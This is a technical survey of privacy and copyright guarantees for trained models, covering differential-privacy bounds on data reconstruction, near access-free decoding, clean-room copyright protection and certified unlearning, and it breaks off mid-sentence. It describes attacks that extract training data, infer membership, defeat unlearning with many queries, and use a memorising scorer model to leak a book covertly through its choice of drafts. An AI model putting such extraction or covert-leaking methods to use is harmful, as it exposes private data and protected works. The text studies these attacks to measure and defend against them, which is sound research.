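Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, consider an attacker who knows the model's weights, the training procedure and every training record except one. The attacker also has a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible value of the missing record. The developer decides what counts as success, such as recovering a number exactly or an image closely enough. Training is *reconstruction robust* if no such attacker's probability of success, averaged over records drawn from the prior, exceeds a stated limit.

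Let κ be the chance of success for the best guess by someone who hasn't seen the model. If training satisfies DP with δ = 0, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

e^ε · κ.

If the developer had trained the model without the missing record, the model would contain nothing about that record, and an attacker who saw it could guess correctly with probability at most κ. Under DP, any event, including a correct guess, is at most e^ε times as likely with the real model as with this one.

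For a random ten-digit number, κ is 1 in 10 billion. At ε = 8 the factor is 2,981, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most about 3 in 10 million, compared with a membership bound of 99.97%. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) extends the first of these bounds to an attacker who can prompt a language model without limit and then submit m guesses. For a random number, this multiplies κ by m, so a list of 1,000 guesses contains the right one with probability at most 3 in 10,000.

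The saving in noise disappears if the attacker already knows a lot. Balle and colleagues prove that a procedure must satisfy DP if, for every pair of candidate records, it prevents exact reconstruction well enough against an attacker who knows the record is one of the two.

### Getting rid of δ

DP-SGD has a positive δ, which makes the bound e^ε · κ + δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for the ten-digit number rises from 3 in 10 million to about 1 in 97,000, and nearly all of that is δ. A longer secret barely lowers the limit, which is still 1 in 100,000 for a random sixteen-digit number.

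DP-SGD doesn't actually publish a record once in 100,000 runs. The pair (ε, δ) is a rough summary of how its output distributions differ, and Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, work with the distributions themselves. They take all the events that have probability at most κ without the record, and ask how probable any of them can become with it. If every training step uses the whole dataset, the answer has a simple form:

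Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + √T/σ).

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, T is the number of steps, and σ is the noise relative to the clipping limit. For ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, √T/σ is about 1.67. An attacker's chance of guessing the secret is then at most 1.3 in a million for ten random digits and about 3 in 100 billion for sixteen.

No such formula exists for random batches, so a program estimates the bound by sampling. It draws N samples of the noise and keeps the fraction κ of them that are the strongest evidence that the record was present. This works well if the attacker has ten or a thousand candidates. For the ten-digit number, the program would need more than 10 billion samples to keep even one.

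Hayes and colleagues tested the bound by fine-tuning the last layer of an image network on CIFAR-10. The attacker saw every noisy gradient and had to pick the missing image out of ten candidates. Their best attack came close to the bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100, so there was little room to improve the bound. The classifier's accuracy was 61.9% at ε = 1 and 89.1% at ε = 10, compared with 93.9% without privacy. By the formula above, raising ε from 1 to 10 also raises the limit on the attacker's success rate from 16% to 76%.

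They also found that ε alone doesn't determine the risk of reconstruction. In runs of 100 steps at ε = 4, the upper limit on an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record was about 20% when each record had a 1% chance of entering a batch, and 35% when that chance was 99%. A developer who cares about reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk directly. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that doing so can cut the noise by 20% at the same level of risk. In one text classification task, the lower noise raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

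### Secrets that are easy to guess

The table applies the full-dataset formula to secrets that are easier to guess, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column gives the noise needed to keep the attacker's gain over guessing below one percentage point, relative to the noise that would do the same for membership inference.

| What the attacker wants | Chance of guessing, κ | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 8 | Noise needed |
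|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random ten-digit number | 1 in 10 billion | 5.5 in 10 billion | 1.3 in a million | 1/80 |
| A name from a list of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.24% | 7.7% | 1/16 |
| One of ten diagnoses | 10% | 16% | 65% | 0.9 |
| A yes/no diagnosis | 50% | 61% | 95% | 2 |

Protecting the random number takes about a thirtieth of the noise needed to hide membership, even if the developer lowers the limit from 1% to one in a million. Protecting one of ten equally likely diagnoses takes almost as much noise as hiding membership. A yes/no diagnosis takes more, because changing the answer can move a gradient twice as far as removing the record.

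κ also depends on what counts as success. Balle and colleagues mention a photograph of a car, where the harm may come from the licence plate and not from the background. Nobody could guess all the pixels, but a plate with four digits has only 10,000 possibilities. At ε = 8, the limit for the plate is 2%.

An attack's average success rate can hide the people most at risk. If 1% of users have the password 123456789, an attacker who always guesses it succeeds only 1% of the time overall, but every time against those users. A test that plants a random number in the data would not detect this problem.

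### What this means for language models

Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, calculate how small ε has to be for different kinds of text. They measure the attacker's advantage, which is how much of the gap between the chance of guessing and certainty the model lets them close. To keep it below 5% for even the most guessable secret of each kind, with δ = 10⁻⁵, the developer needs:

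| Secret | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 17.8 |
| Name in an email, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password chosen by a person | 0.25 |

The figure for names is based on emails from the energy company Enron and uses GPT-2 to represent the attacker's knowledge of which names fit the context. The figure for passwords assumes that a few passwords are extremely common.

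The bounds for guessable secrets may be too pessimistic. Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP on 100 planted secrets, each of which was one of ten invented tokens. At ε = 10, their attack on the finished model recovered the secrets much less often than the bound allows. An optimal attack on a simplified Gaussian version nearly reached the bound when all the secrets were equally likely, but not when some were much more common than others. The researchers warn developers not to treat such results as a general excuse for weaker privacy.

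In ordinary text, the attacker's best source of guesses may be the rest of the training data, which Che and colleagues count as part of the prior. If a person's address is in a private email and also on a public page in the training data, κ may be close to 1, and the bound then gives the email no protection. This is a reasonable way to measure what the email itself adds, but it won't reassure somebody who doesn't want the model to output their address. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) similarly argues that reconstruction bounds limit how much training raises a text's probability above the prior, whereas extraction depends on how likely the model is to output the text at all.

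Guessing also complicates tests of private models. With DP at ε = 4 and δ = 0, keeping the success rate of a single guess below 10% requires κ to be at most 0.1/e⁴, or about 1 in 550. Che's team trained Pythia-410m, a 410-million-parameter language model, at ε = 4 on planted texts that the original model had written. Guessing without access to the trained model recovered 32.1% of the texts that were easier to guess than this threshold, and none of the 39 harder ones. Extraction from the trained model recovered nothing in either group. So if an attack on such a model recovers an easy text, the recovery may be a lucky guess rather than evidence of memorization.

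For truly random secrets, the bound is useful even for a model with a billion parameters. VaultGemma's guarantee limits the chance of extracting a random ten-digit number from one training sequence to less than 1 in a billion per guess. If the number is in seven sequences, group privacy raises the limit to about 1 in 7,000, which is still much more informative than the corresponding membership bound. With many more copies, the guarantee no longer limits extraction, although real attacks may still fail. Noor and colleagues extracted none of their planted texts at ε = 3, 5 or 8, even those repeated 50 times, although group privacy for 50 copies raises ε from 3 to 150.

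### How precisely can an attacker estimate a number?

Reconstruction robustness sets a threshold for success. For a number such as an income or a pixel's brightness, the size of the attacker's error may matter more. Hannun, Guo and van der Maaten (2021), in *Measuring Data Leakage in Machine-Learning Models with Fisher Information*, bound that error with a quantity they call Fisher information loss, η. It measures how sharply the probability of the released model changes when somebody slightly changes the record. If the developer trains a model without noise and then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its weights,

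η = ‖J‖/σ,

where ‖J‖ is the most that the weights can move per unit of change in the record. Any *unbiased* estimate of a number in the record then has a standard deviation of at least 1/η. An estimate is unbiased if it is right on average, whatever the true value is.

Suppose a town publishes the average income of 1,000 households after adding noise with a standard deviation of $100. Raising one income by a dollar raises the average by a tenth of a cent, so η is 0.001/100, and the attacker's error is at least $100,000. An attacker who knows the other 999 incomes can multiply the published average by 1,000 and subtract them, but this also multiplies the noise by 1,000.

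However, an attacker who knows that every household in town earns between $45,000 and $55,000 can guess $50,000 and be within $5,000. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guess is biased, staying at $50,000 whatever the household earns. The theorem has a version for biased estimates, but its limit depends on how much the estimate changes with the true value, so the developer has to assume something about the attacker's prior knowledge. Hannun and colleagues also point out that when an attacker estimates several numbers together, a biased method can have a lower total error than any unbiased one.

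Guo, Karrer and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning*, derive a similar bound from Rényi DP and extend the Fisher version to DP-SGD. In their example, where ages range from 0 to 100 and the order-2 Rényi ε is 2, an unbiased estimate of somebody's age has a typical error of almost 20 years. But if the data come from a clinic whose patients are all between 60 and 80, guessing 70 is never off by more than 10 years.

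The Fisher bound can be much tighter than the Rényi bound because it applies to one record in one dataset, so, like other per-instance bounds, it has to stay secret. Guo, Karrer and colleagues compared the two on a linear classifier of handwritten zeros and ones, which had 99.95% accuracy with noise of 0.01 on each weight. The Rényi bound on the mean squared error per pixel was about 0.02, while the Fisher bound was above 1 for every image. Pixels range from 0 to 1, so even a random guess has an error below 1, and they conclude that all the images are safe from reconstruction. Their conclusion holds only for unbiased attackers, since guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of at most 0.25.

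A test with a real attack shows the same limitation. Guo, Karrer and colleagues took an attack that Balle and colleagues had designed for linear models and strengthened it by giving the attacker each image's label. With noise of only 0.00001, the Fisher bound predicted well which images the attack could rebuild, but the attack's error on some images was below the minimum the bound is supposed to set. Guo, Karrer and colleagues suggest that bias in the attack explains this.

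For small convolutional networks trained with DP-SGD, the Fisher bound stayed above 1 up to 97% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 95% for the Rényi bound. On CIFAR-10, both fell below 1 at about 55% accuracy. The method needs second derivatives for every training example, which takes a lot of computation and memory in larger networks. It also assumes that records consist of continuous numbers, so the bound has no direct meaning for text, where changing a word is not a small change in a number.

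### A membership attacker who knows less

A developer who does need to hide membership can assume a weaker attacker rather than one with a harder goal. DP protects a record even if the attacker chose all the others. *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci, 2023) assumes an attacker who sees the whole model but neither knows nor influences the training data. It also assumes the target is a typical record, drawn from the same distribution as the rest.

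The other records then act as noise, because the attacker doesn't know their gradients, so even training without added noise can have a guarantee. As before, μ is the shift between two standard normal distributions that are as hard to tell apart as the two cases, so an attacker is right at most Φ(μ/2) of the time. For one training step with d trained weights and a batch of n records, Leemann and colleagues find that μ is roughly √(d/n) if the record's gradient is no more unusual than expected.

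The tests used models with 650 to 2,580 trained weights. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise added to each coordinate of the averaged gradient.

| Dataset | Trained weights | μ | Highest attack accuracy | Noise for DP | Noise against the weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (last layer) | 650 | 0.66 | 63% | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 (last layer) | 650 | 0.86 | 67% | 1.89 | 0 |
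| Adult (incomes) | 1,026 | 1.43 | 76% | 1.43 | 0 |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 2,580 | 1.84 | 82% | 2.62 | 0 |

In these tests, the developer added either no noise or as much as DP requires. Once the target was too strict for ordinary training to meet, the new analysis required at least as much noise as DP, so the researchers used the DP level. They acknowledge that a better analysis of training with noise might lower the amount needed.

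The saving doesn't carry over to large models, because μ grows with the number of weights. For a LoRA adapter with 1 million weights and a batch of 64, μ is about 125 after a single step, which is too large to rule out any attack. The batch would need about a million examples to bring μ down to 1. DP-SGD's guarantee doesn't weaken as the model grows, so a developer fine-tuning a language model would have to use the full DP noise. The assumption about the data is also hard to defend for text from the web, because an attacker can publish pages that a developer may later collect.

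## Can a model's outputs be certified not to copy a protected text?

Reconstruction bounds limit what an attacker can work out from a model's weights. A publisher may worry only that a chatbot will recite long passages of a book. A company that keeps its weights secret can address this by controlling only the outputs. It compares its model's outputs with those of an anchor model, trained without the book, and limits how much more likely any text can be than under the anchor model. For long passages this limit can be extremely strict, but in practice developers often set it too loosely to exclude anything.

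### Near access-freeness

To prove copying under US law, a copyright holder has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition on this idea. Let p be the model that users see and q an anchor model for a given work. Then p is *near access-free* with a budget of K nats if, for every protected work, every prompt x and every set E of outputs,

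Pr[p(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^K · Pr[q(x) ∈ E].

E could be the set of all texts substantially similar to a chapter of the book. If the anchor produces one of these by chance once in 10^30 answers, then with a budget of 10 nats, p produces one at most about twice in 10^26 answers. A weaker version of the definition limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the outputs of p.

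The inequality resembles DP's, but it applies to the answer to one prompt, not to the trained model. A model whose weights contain the whole book can satisfy it, and training needs no noise. The definition also allows small leaks that would matter for privacy. A budget of 0.69 nats lets any output become twice as likely as it is under the anchor. That is harmless for a chapter of a novel, but a yes/no diagnosis to which the anchor gives a probability of one half could then be output with certainty. Since the guarantee covers only the outputs of p, it gives no protection once someone has the underlying weights.

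If a user pastes in a poem and asks the model to repeat it, the definition allows the copy because the anchor will repeat the poem too. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor.

### Two models trained on separate shards

Training a separate anchor for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two shards, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each. Whichever work is at issue, one of the two models, q₁ or q₂, has never seen it. The combined model gives each output the smaller of its two probabilities, rescaled so that they add up to 1:

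p(y|x) = min(q₁(y|x), q₂(y|x)) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, and the budget for prompt x is −ln Z(x). Suppose each model outputs a different memorised text half the time and otherwise produces ordinary prose, with the same probabilities in both models. Each memorised text has probability zero under the other model, so the combined model never outputs either text. Only the ordinary prose contributes to the sum, so Z(x) is ½ and the budget is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

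This method works only if no protected text appears in both shards. If a text can appear in up to m documents, the developer needs m + 1 shards, so each model learns from less data. In a test with language models of 350 million parameters, the combined model predicted text slightly better than either of the models trained on a single shard (a loss of 3.16 compared with 3.2). The experiment didn't compare it with one model trained on all the data.

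Another version keeps a model trained on everything and filters its outputs. The program redraws until it gets an output to which the full model assigns at most e^k times the probability that each shard model does. The budget is then k plus a term that grows as acceptance becomes rarer. Vyas and colleagues tested this by training an image generator on CIFAR-10 with many added copies of two pictures. The filter rejected 3.5% of outputs, and none of 2,000 accepted images was a copy of either picture. Although the budget was about 347 nats, the probability of an exact copy is still negligible because a typical image of this size has a surprisal of over 5,000 nats.

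### Anchored decoding

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, apply the definition to large language models that already exist. Their anchor, TinyComma, has 1.8 billion parameters and was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It restrains a stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, whose training data may include protected books. The service produces each token as follows:

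1. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token, p_s for the anchor and p_r for the stronger model.
2. The program mixes them in proportion to p_s^(1−w) · p_r^w. It chooses the largest weight w, up to 1, at which the KL divergence from the anchor stays within the current allowance.
3. It draws a token from the mixture and subtracts the divergence from the allowance.
4. It adds k nats for the next token and carries over anything unspent.

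For an answer of up to T tokens, the total budget is K = kT. Suppose the stronger model gives the next word in a memorised passage a 99% probability, while the anchor gives it 1%. Using the stronger model unchanged would use 4.5 nats of the budget. With an allowance of 0.5 nats per token, the mixture gives the word a probability of only 22%. But if the two models agreed on the previous nine tokens, the program has 5 nats available, including the current token's allowance, and can use the stronger model unchanged.

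Copying tends to start early in an answer, so the program also checks the prompt. It finds the five prompt tokens with the highest log-ratios of the stronger model's probability to the anchor's, averages those log-ratios and deducts the result from the initial allowance. If the prompt is the famous opening of a novel, the service therefore uses only the anchor for the first few tokens of the answer.

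He et al. measured copying on excerpts from 16 protected novels. The table shows the best quality each method achieved while closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between Llama and the anchor. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that are supported. Another language model rated fluency from 1 to 5. CP-Fuse and TokenSwap are earlier ways to combine two models.

| | Factual accuracy | Fluency |
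|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. A byte-level version allows anchors whose vocabulary differs from Llama's, such as the 7-billion-parameter Comma. Comma and Llama together scored 0.52 for accuracy and 4.23 for fluency. Comma alone scored 0.16 and 4.1, so adding Llama mainly improved factual accuracy.

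### When a budget excludes nothing

The certificate may add little to the measured reduction in copying, which doesn't depend on it. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) compares the budget, K, with the anchor's surprisal for the protected text, S. A model that always outputs the text has a divergence of exactly S from the anchor, so if K is at least S, the budget permits that model and the certificate gives no guarantee against copying that text. This holds for both the average and worst-case versions of the budget.

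Vijayavallabh measured the surprisal of passages from protected books under TinyComma, the anchor model. The median for a 50-token window was 159.8 nats, meaning that TinyComma would write such a window by chance about once in 10^69 attempts. The setting used by He et al. is 3 nats per token with answers of up to 200 tokens, for a total budget of 600 nats. That is nearly four times what copying the median window would require, and it exceeds the surprisal of all 758 passages tested.

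Lowering the allowance to 0.5 nats per token gives a budget of 100 nats, which is below the surprisal but still allows the window to appear with probability 0.63, because KL divergence is an average. A model could recite the window 63% of the time, contributing 159.8 nats each time, and behave like the anchor otherwise, for an average of about 100. A worst-case budget of 100 nats would limit the probability to e^(100−159.8), or about 1 in 10^26. A worst-case version built by He and colleagues had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but lower factual accuracy. With a budget of 600 nats, its guarantee would be vacuous too.

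Longer passages don't solve the problem, because the budget and the surprisal both grow with length. A short passage inside a long answer is less protected, because the whole answer's budget could go towards it. With 200-token answers, any allowance above 0.8 nats per token makes the guarantee vacuous for the median window.

A service may not copy even when its certificate is vacuous. In tests with nine pairs of models, Vijayavallabh found that copying began only when the allowance per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the anchor's surprisal per token, which is about 3.2 nats for the median window. At allowances between 0.8 nats per token and the point where copying began, anchored decoding prevented copying, but this result is experimental, and a different prompt or book might give another.

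### Choosing among the anchor's own outputs

Vijayavallabh proposes a method whose budget doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The service draws n complete answers from the anchor, scores them by any rule and shows the user the highest-scoring one. A text can appear only if it is among those n answers, so its probability is at most n times its probability under the anchor, and the worst-case budget for the whole answer is ln n. With 64 answers, the budget is 4.16 nats, and the median window appears with a probability of at most 10^−67.6.

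This figure covers only the exact window. Near copies can take too many forms for anyone to add up the anchor's probabilities for all of them, so a rights holder has to sample the anchor instead. If N sampled answers to a given prompt contain no near copy, the anchor's near-copy rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence, and the rate for an answer selected from n drafts is below 3n/N. Certifying a rate under 1% with 64 drafts takes 19,200 samples with no near copy, and the result applies only to that prompt.

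On a server running only the anchor, generating the 64 drafts takes 21.8 times as much compute as generating one answer with anchored decoding. An individual user may still wait less, because the drafts can be generated in parallel and without the large model. When the large model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, generating a batch of drafts took 22% as long as anchored decoding.

In the main comparison of answer quality, language models judged answers to 500 prompts against those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scoring 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. Choosing among 64 drafts raised the average score by 0.10 over a single draft. Anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token, a setting at which the certificate isn't vacuous for the window, had no measurable effect. However, the main judge gave the same verdict on only about a third of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed, and there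 were no human raters.

Other comparisons favour anchored decoding. Selection with two drafts took somewhat less computation than anchored decoding but scored slightly lower. Selection also scored clearly lower when Llama ran in its normal chat format and the allowance was large enough to use Llama almost unchanged. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, anchored decoding answered 61.8% of questions correctly and selection 19.0%, but anchored decoding again needed an allowance so large that its guarantee was vacuous. Selection works better when the anchor can already do the task sometimes. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common answer among 32 drafts from Comma raised accuracy from 32.0% to 54.6%.

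A scoring model that had memorised the book could pass the text to a user in code through its choice of drafts, a little with each answer. The budgets for each answer add up, and 38 answers use 158 nats, just under the surprisal of the median window. So unless the developer can trust the scorer, users who might pool their answers can receive at most 38 in total. The scorer in the main comparison, a Qwen model, was not vetted. Replacing it with Comma cut the gain to 0.04 according to one judge and to about 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, according to another.

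### Copying without breaking the definition

Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can be near access-free and still reproduce its training data word for word. One proof uses the two-shard construction. Suppose the training procedure stores every work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect, and returns the work when a prompt matches the description. For such a prompt, the model trained on the work always outputs it, while the other model outputs it with probability, say, 10^−30. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which is 10^−30 for the work and zero for everything else, so after rescaling it outputs the work every time.

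This is consistent with the theorem because the budget depends on the prompt. Here the budget is −ln(10^−30), or 69 nats, which equals the other model's surprisal for the work. A developer could avoid this by requiring the same small budget for every prompt.

Cohen's other proof shows that even a fixed budget isn't enough, because it applies to each answer separately. Suppose an anchor answers every prompt with a fair coin toss. The protected model does the same, except that when a user asks about a position in the training data, it slightly favours the correct bit. With a budget of 0.1 nats, it can give the correct bit 55% of the time. Asking the same question about 1,250 times and taking the majority answer identifies the bit with at least 99.9% reliability. By repeating this for every position, a user can recover the entire dataset without knowing anything about it beforehand. Over m prompts,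 the total budget can grow to mK, which eventually exceeds the surprisal of any text.

Both proofs rely on training procedures designed to leak, so they show that the definition has a gap, but not how often ordinary models would copy. Cohen also discusses an attack on real image generators by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who generated images repeatedly and kept the one closest to a protected image. With the protected image's original caption as the prompt, this raised the success rate from 0.4% to 13.6%. Unlike the original filter, theirs fixed the share of outputs it accepted instead of the threshold k, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it.

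In *The Access–Similarity Lens*, Saha, Huang and colleagues extend Cohen's construction to attackers who want to confirm that a particular work was in the training data or to reconstruct it. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and an image generator, and found that making Vyas and colleagues' filter stricter barely reduced membership inference or reconstruction. Training with DP reduced both. The membership result is unsurprising, since near access-freeness does not guarantee that the works a model was trained on stay hidden, but the reconstruction result suggests that the filter can also fail to prevent copying, which is its purpose.

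Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann also object on legal grounds that copying a work is still infringement even if the defendant would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that comparison with an anchor is not a legal defence. On this view, the certificate helps only by making a similar output unlikely.

### Protecting users who try not to copy

Cohen proposes comparing what users end up producing rather than single answers. The proposal is called *clean-room copyright protection*, after the practice of having engineers build a compatible product from a description, without seeing the original. A user is β-blameless if, for every work, they would have at most a β chance of producing something substantially similar to it using a model trained without that work or anything derived from it. A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user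 has at most a κ chance of copying any protected work with the real model. The guarantee covers any number of prompts and whatever the user already knows. It doesn't protect someone who sets out to copy a book, because they would also succeed with a model trained without it.

Cohen proves that training with DP meets this definition if no protected work's expression appears in more than one training record. For N protected works, the guarantee is

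κ = (e^ε · N + 1) · β + N · δ.

The bound includes the factor N because the user might copy any of the N works. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion. With ε = 5, 20,000 works and a negligible δ, a β of one in a billion limits the copying risk to 0.3%. With a β of one in a million, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The δ also has to be much smaller than usual, since δ = 10⁻⁵ would add 20 percentage points to the bound.

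The new definition therefore fixes the problem of repeated prompts, but the only known way to meet it adds the noise that near access-freeness avoids. Cohen considers it hopeless to remove every shared quotation, parody and derivative from pretraining data, but possible, though expensive, to do so for fine-tuning sets of tens of thousands of items. Nobody, including the user, can check a user's β. Cohen suggests settling disputes with a simpler rule, under which the model's provider pays if the copied work appeared too often in the training data.

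### Where a clean anchor would come from

Certificates based on an anchor model assume that the anchor was not trained on the protected text. Vijayavallabh contaminated some anchors by fine-tuning them on protected passages. Using a hostile scorer to choose among 64 drafts then made copying up to seven times as frequent as with the anchor alone. With clean anchors, the same attack recovered nothing from 100 passages.

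Testing for contamination is difficult because short prompts can fail to reveal memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorised some of the books, reproduced nothing when prompted with 14 tokens of each passage, but copied from 31 of 50 passages when prompted with 150. Of two OLMo 2 models, trained on openly available data, one copied from up to 2 of 50 passages and the other from up to 6. Open licences don't rule out contamination either. Cohen notes that even a licensed derivative work can pass protected text on to the model. Vyas and colleagues suggest training the anchor only on data from before the work existed. This excludes a new novel much more safely, but older books would need anchors trained on correspondingly older data.

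If the developer knows which works to protect, a blocklist takes fewer resources than a certificate. Vijayavallabh tested a filter that blocks word sequences from listed books. It cut the share of the protected text that a memorising model reproduced almost word for word from 42% to 2%, and it didn't interfere with any of 850 ordinary prompts. A certificate can also cover books that aren't on the list, which the filter doesn't protect.

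The largest openly licensed anchor to pass Vijayavallabh's tests was Comma, which has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Selection can't add knowledge the anchor lacks. In the biography test, only about 4% of the claims in the selected answers were supported, no better than the anchor's rate. Anchored decoding can add that knowledge from a stronger model, but in these tests it did so only at budgets too large to rule out copying a 50-token passage. Vijayavallabh doesn't know where a vetted anchor of frontier quality would come from.

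## Can tests on outputs certify that a model has forgotten?

Certificates based on an anchor model need a second model that never saw the protected text. A simpler approach is to ask the model questions, judge its answers and use statistics to turn the results into a guarantee about further questions. This works for a model of any size, because it doesn't require analysing the weights. But the guarantee covers only questions drawn the same way as the test questions, and a model can pass while its weights still hold everything it was supposed to forget.

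### How conformal prediction sets a limit

Conformal prediction uses past results to set a limit that a new result will stay within with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer has 99 test questions and scores each by the number of attempts the model needs to produce an acceptable answer. If a new question comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest test score. If that score is 47 and the developer allows 47 attempts, the model will produce an acceptable answer to a new question at least 90% of the time.

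With n scores and an error rate of α, the limit is the kth score in order, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The argument does not depend on the model or the distribution of the scores.

The 90% is an average over new questions and over possible sets of test questions. For a single set of 99 questions, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

### Redrafting until a verifier approves

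*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models at Google. A Gemma model with 12 or 27 billion parameters answers each question. A verifier, Gemini 3 Pro, scores the answer from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids revealing anything about a given person or topic. An answer passes if it scores at least 9. Otherwise, the Gemma model gets its earlier attempts with the verifier's objections and generates another answer. Conformal prediction sets the maximum number of attempts, and if none passes, the user gets the highest-scoring one.

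The theorem guarantees that the final answer passes with probability at least 1 − α on average over questions, but not for each question. If the method always fails on one question in ten, the 90% guarantee can still hold, although anyone who asks one of those questions gets a leaking answer every time. A stricter calibration protects the developer against an unlucky set of test questions, but its guarantee is still an average over new questions.

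The target pass rate was 90%. Across 14 combinations of model and test, the actual rate ranged from 80.7% to 96.4%, and half were below 90%. The model averaged 3 to 20 attempts per question, with limits ranging from 13 to 100. The researchers report up to 93% fewer unlearning errors, but they describe the baseline as earlier unlearning methods in one place and the unmodified model in another.

An answer can pass the verifier and still reveal information. When the model had to hide information about J.K. Rowling, it needed 21 attempts to produce an accepted answer to a question about when the first Harry Potter book came out. That answer still placed the start of a popular fantasy series for young readers in the late 1990s. The verifier's instructions also give full marks to a refusal. For open questions, a program that showed a fixed refusal after the last failed attempt would therefore pass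 almost every time, more often than the theorem's 90%.

If the verifier is wrong about a final answer with probability ε, the guarantee falls to (1 − α)(1 − ε), or 81% when both are 10%. This assumes the verifier's errors don't depend on the answer. In a simulation that flipped 10% of verdicts at random, the true pass rate stayed above the bound. But repeated attempts give the verifier more chances to miss a leak. If it misses one leaking answer in ten, it will miss at least one of ten such answers 65% of the time. The developer therefore has to measure ε on final answers, not on typical first attempts.

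In these experiments, the verifier's prompt also contained the correct answer to each question. A real service wouldn't have the answer to every question a user might ask, and storing the answers would mean keeping the information it had promised to forget.

### Bounding leaks from an image generator

Researchers usually test whether an image generator has forgotten a concept by searching for prompts that still produce it. The result depends on how long they search. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) attacked three models that were supposed to have forgotten sexual content. When they raised the number of queries from 100 to 10,000, the attacks' success rates rose from 0% for all three models to 8%, 60% and 65%.

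One method estimates an upper bound on the probability that a model leaks a concept it was meant to forget. It takes the embedding of a prompt (the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model) and shifts it along a direction associated with the concept. A classifier checks that the shifted embedding still expresses the concept. If it does, the model generates an image, and a second classifier checks the image for the concept. An embedding that fails the first check counts as a leak because it didn't test whether the model had forgotten the concept.

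The bound adds both failure rates, both classifiers' error rates and an allowance for sampling error in each of the four estimates. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample of ln(1/δ)/(2t²) independent cases is enough to keep an estimate from being more than t too low, except with probability δ. For t = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, that is about 138,000 cases. This is the calculation for violent images from SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning, at 99% confidence:

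| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Shifted embeddings that failed the first check | 0.268 |
| Generated images classified as violent | 0.158 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 0.134 |
| Error rate of the image classifier | 0.137 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.040 |
| Upper bound on leakage | 0.737 |

With these classifiers, the bound would be 0.579 even if the model never produced a violent image. The lowest bound for an unlearned version of the same model, averaged over violence and two other harmful categories, is 0.168. That average is hard to reconcile with the example unless the steering and the classifiers worked much better in the runs that produced it.

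Across 36 combinations of model, unlearning method and type of concept, the average bounds on the leak rate ranged from 0.051 to 0.711. In four of them, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. The theorem allows this because it limits the average leak rate over a chosen distribution of shifted embeddings, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can use it every time. Mansi and colleagues found that the successful attack prompts were mostly incoherent text, which the direction they chose for shifting the embeddings may have missed.

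The 138,000 cases are also less varied than their number suggests, because the program made them all by shifting the embeddings of 600 prompts, about 230 times each. The small sampling allowance is therefore valid only for variations on those prompts. To cover new prompts from the same source, a cautious developer would count only the 600 prompts as independent, which would raise the total allowance from 0.04 to about 0.29.

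Language models have the same problem with unfamiliar prompts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that unlearning methods perform poorly even when users ask plain questions in a different format. A developer can add known formats and attacks to the test set, but the guarantee would cover only that mixture, not attacks invented later.

### Certification without a retrained reference

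Neither method compares the model with one retrained without the deleted data. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, examine whether a developer can certify that the two models match without having the retrained one. They taught invented facts to nine language models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, and tried to remove some of the facts. They also trained the 45 reference models that a developer would normally lack, to check the certificate.

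Their first certificate had three tests:

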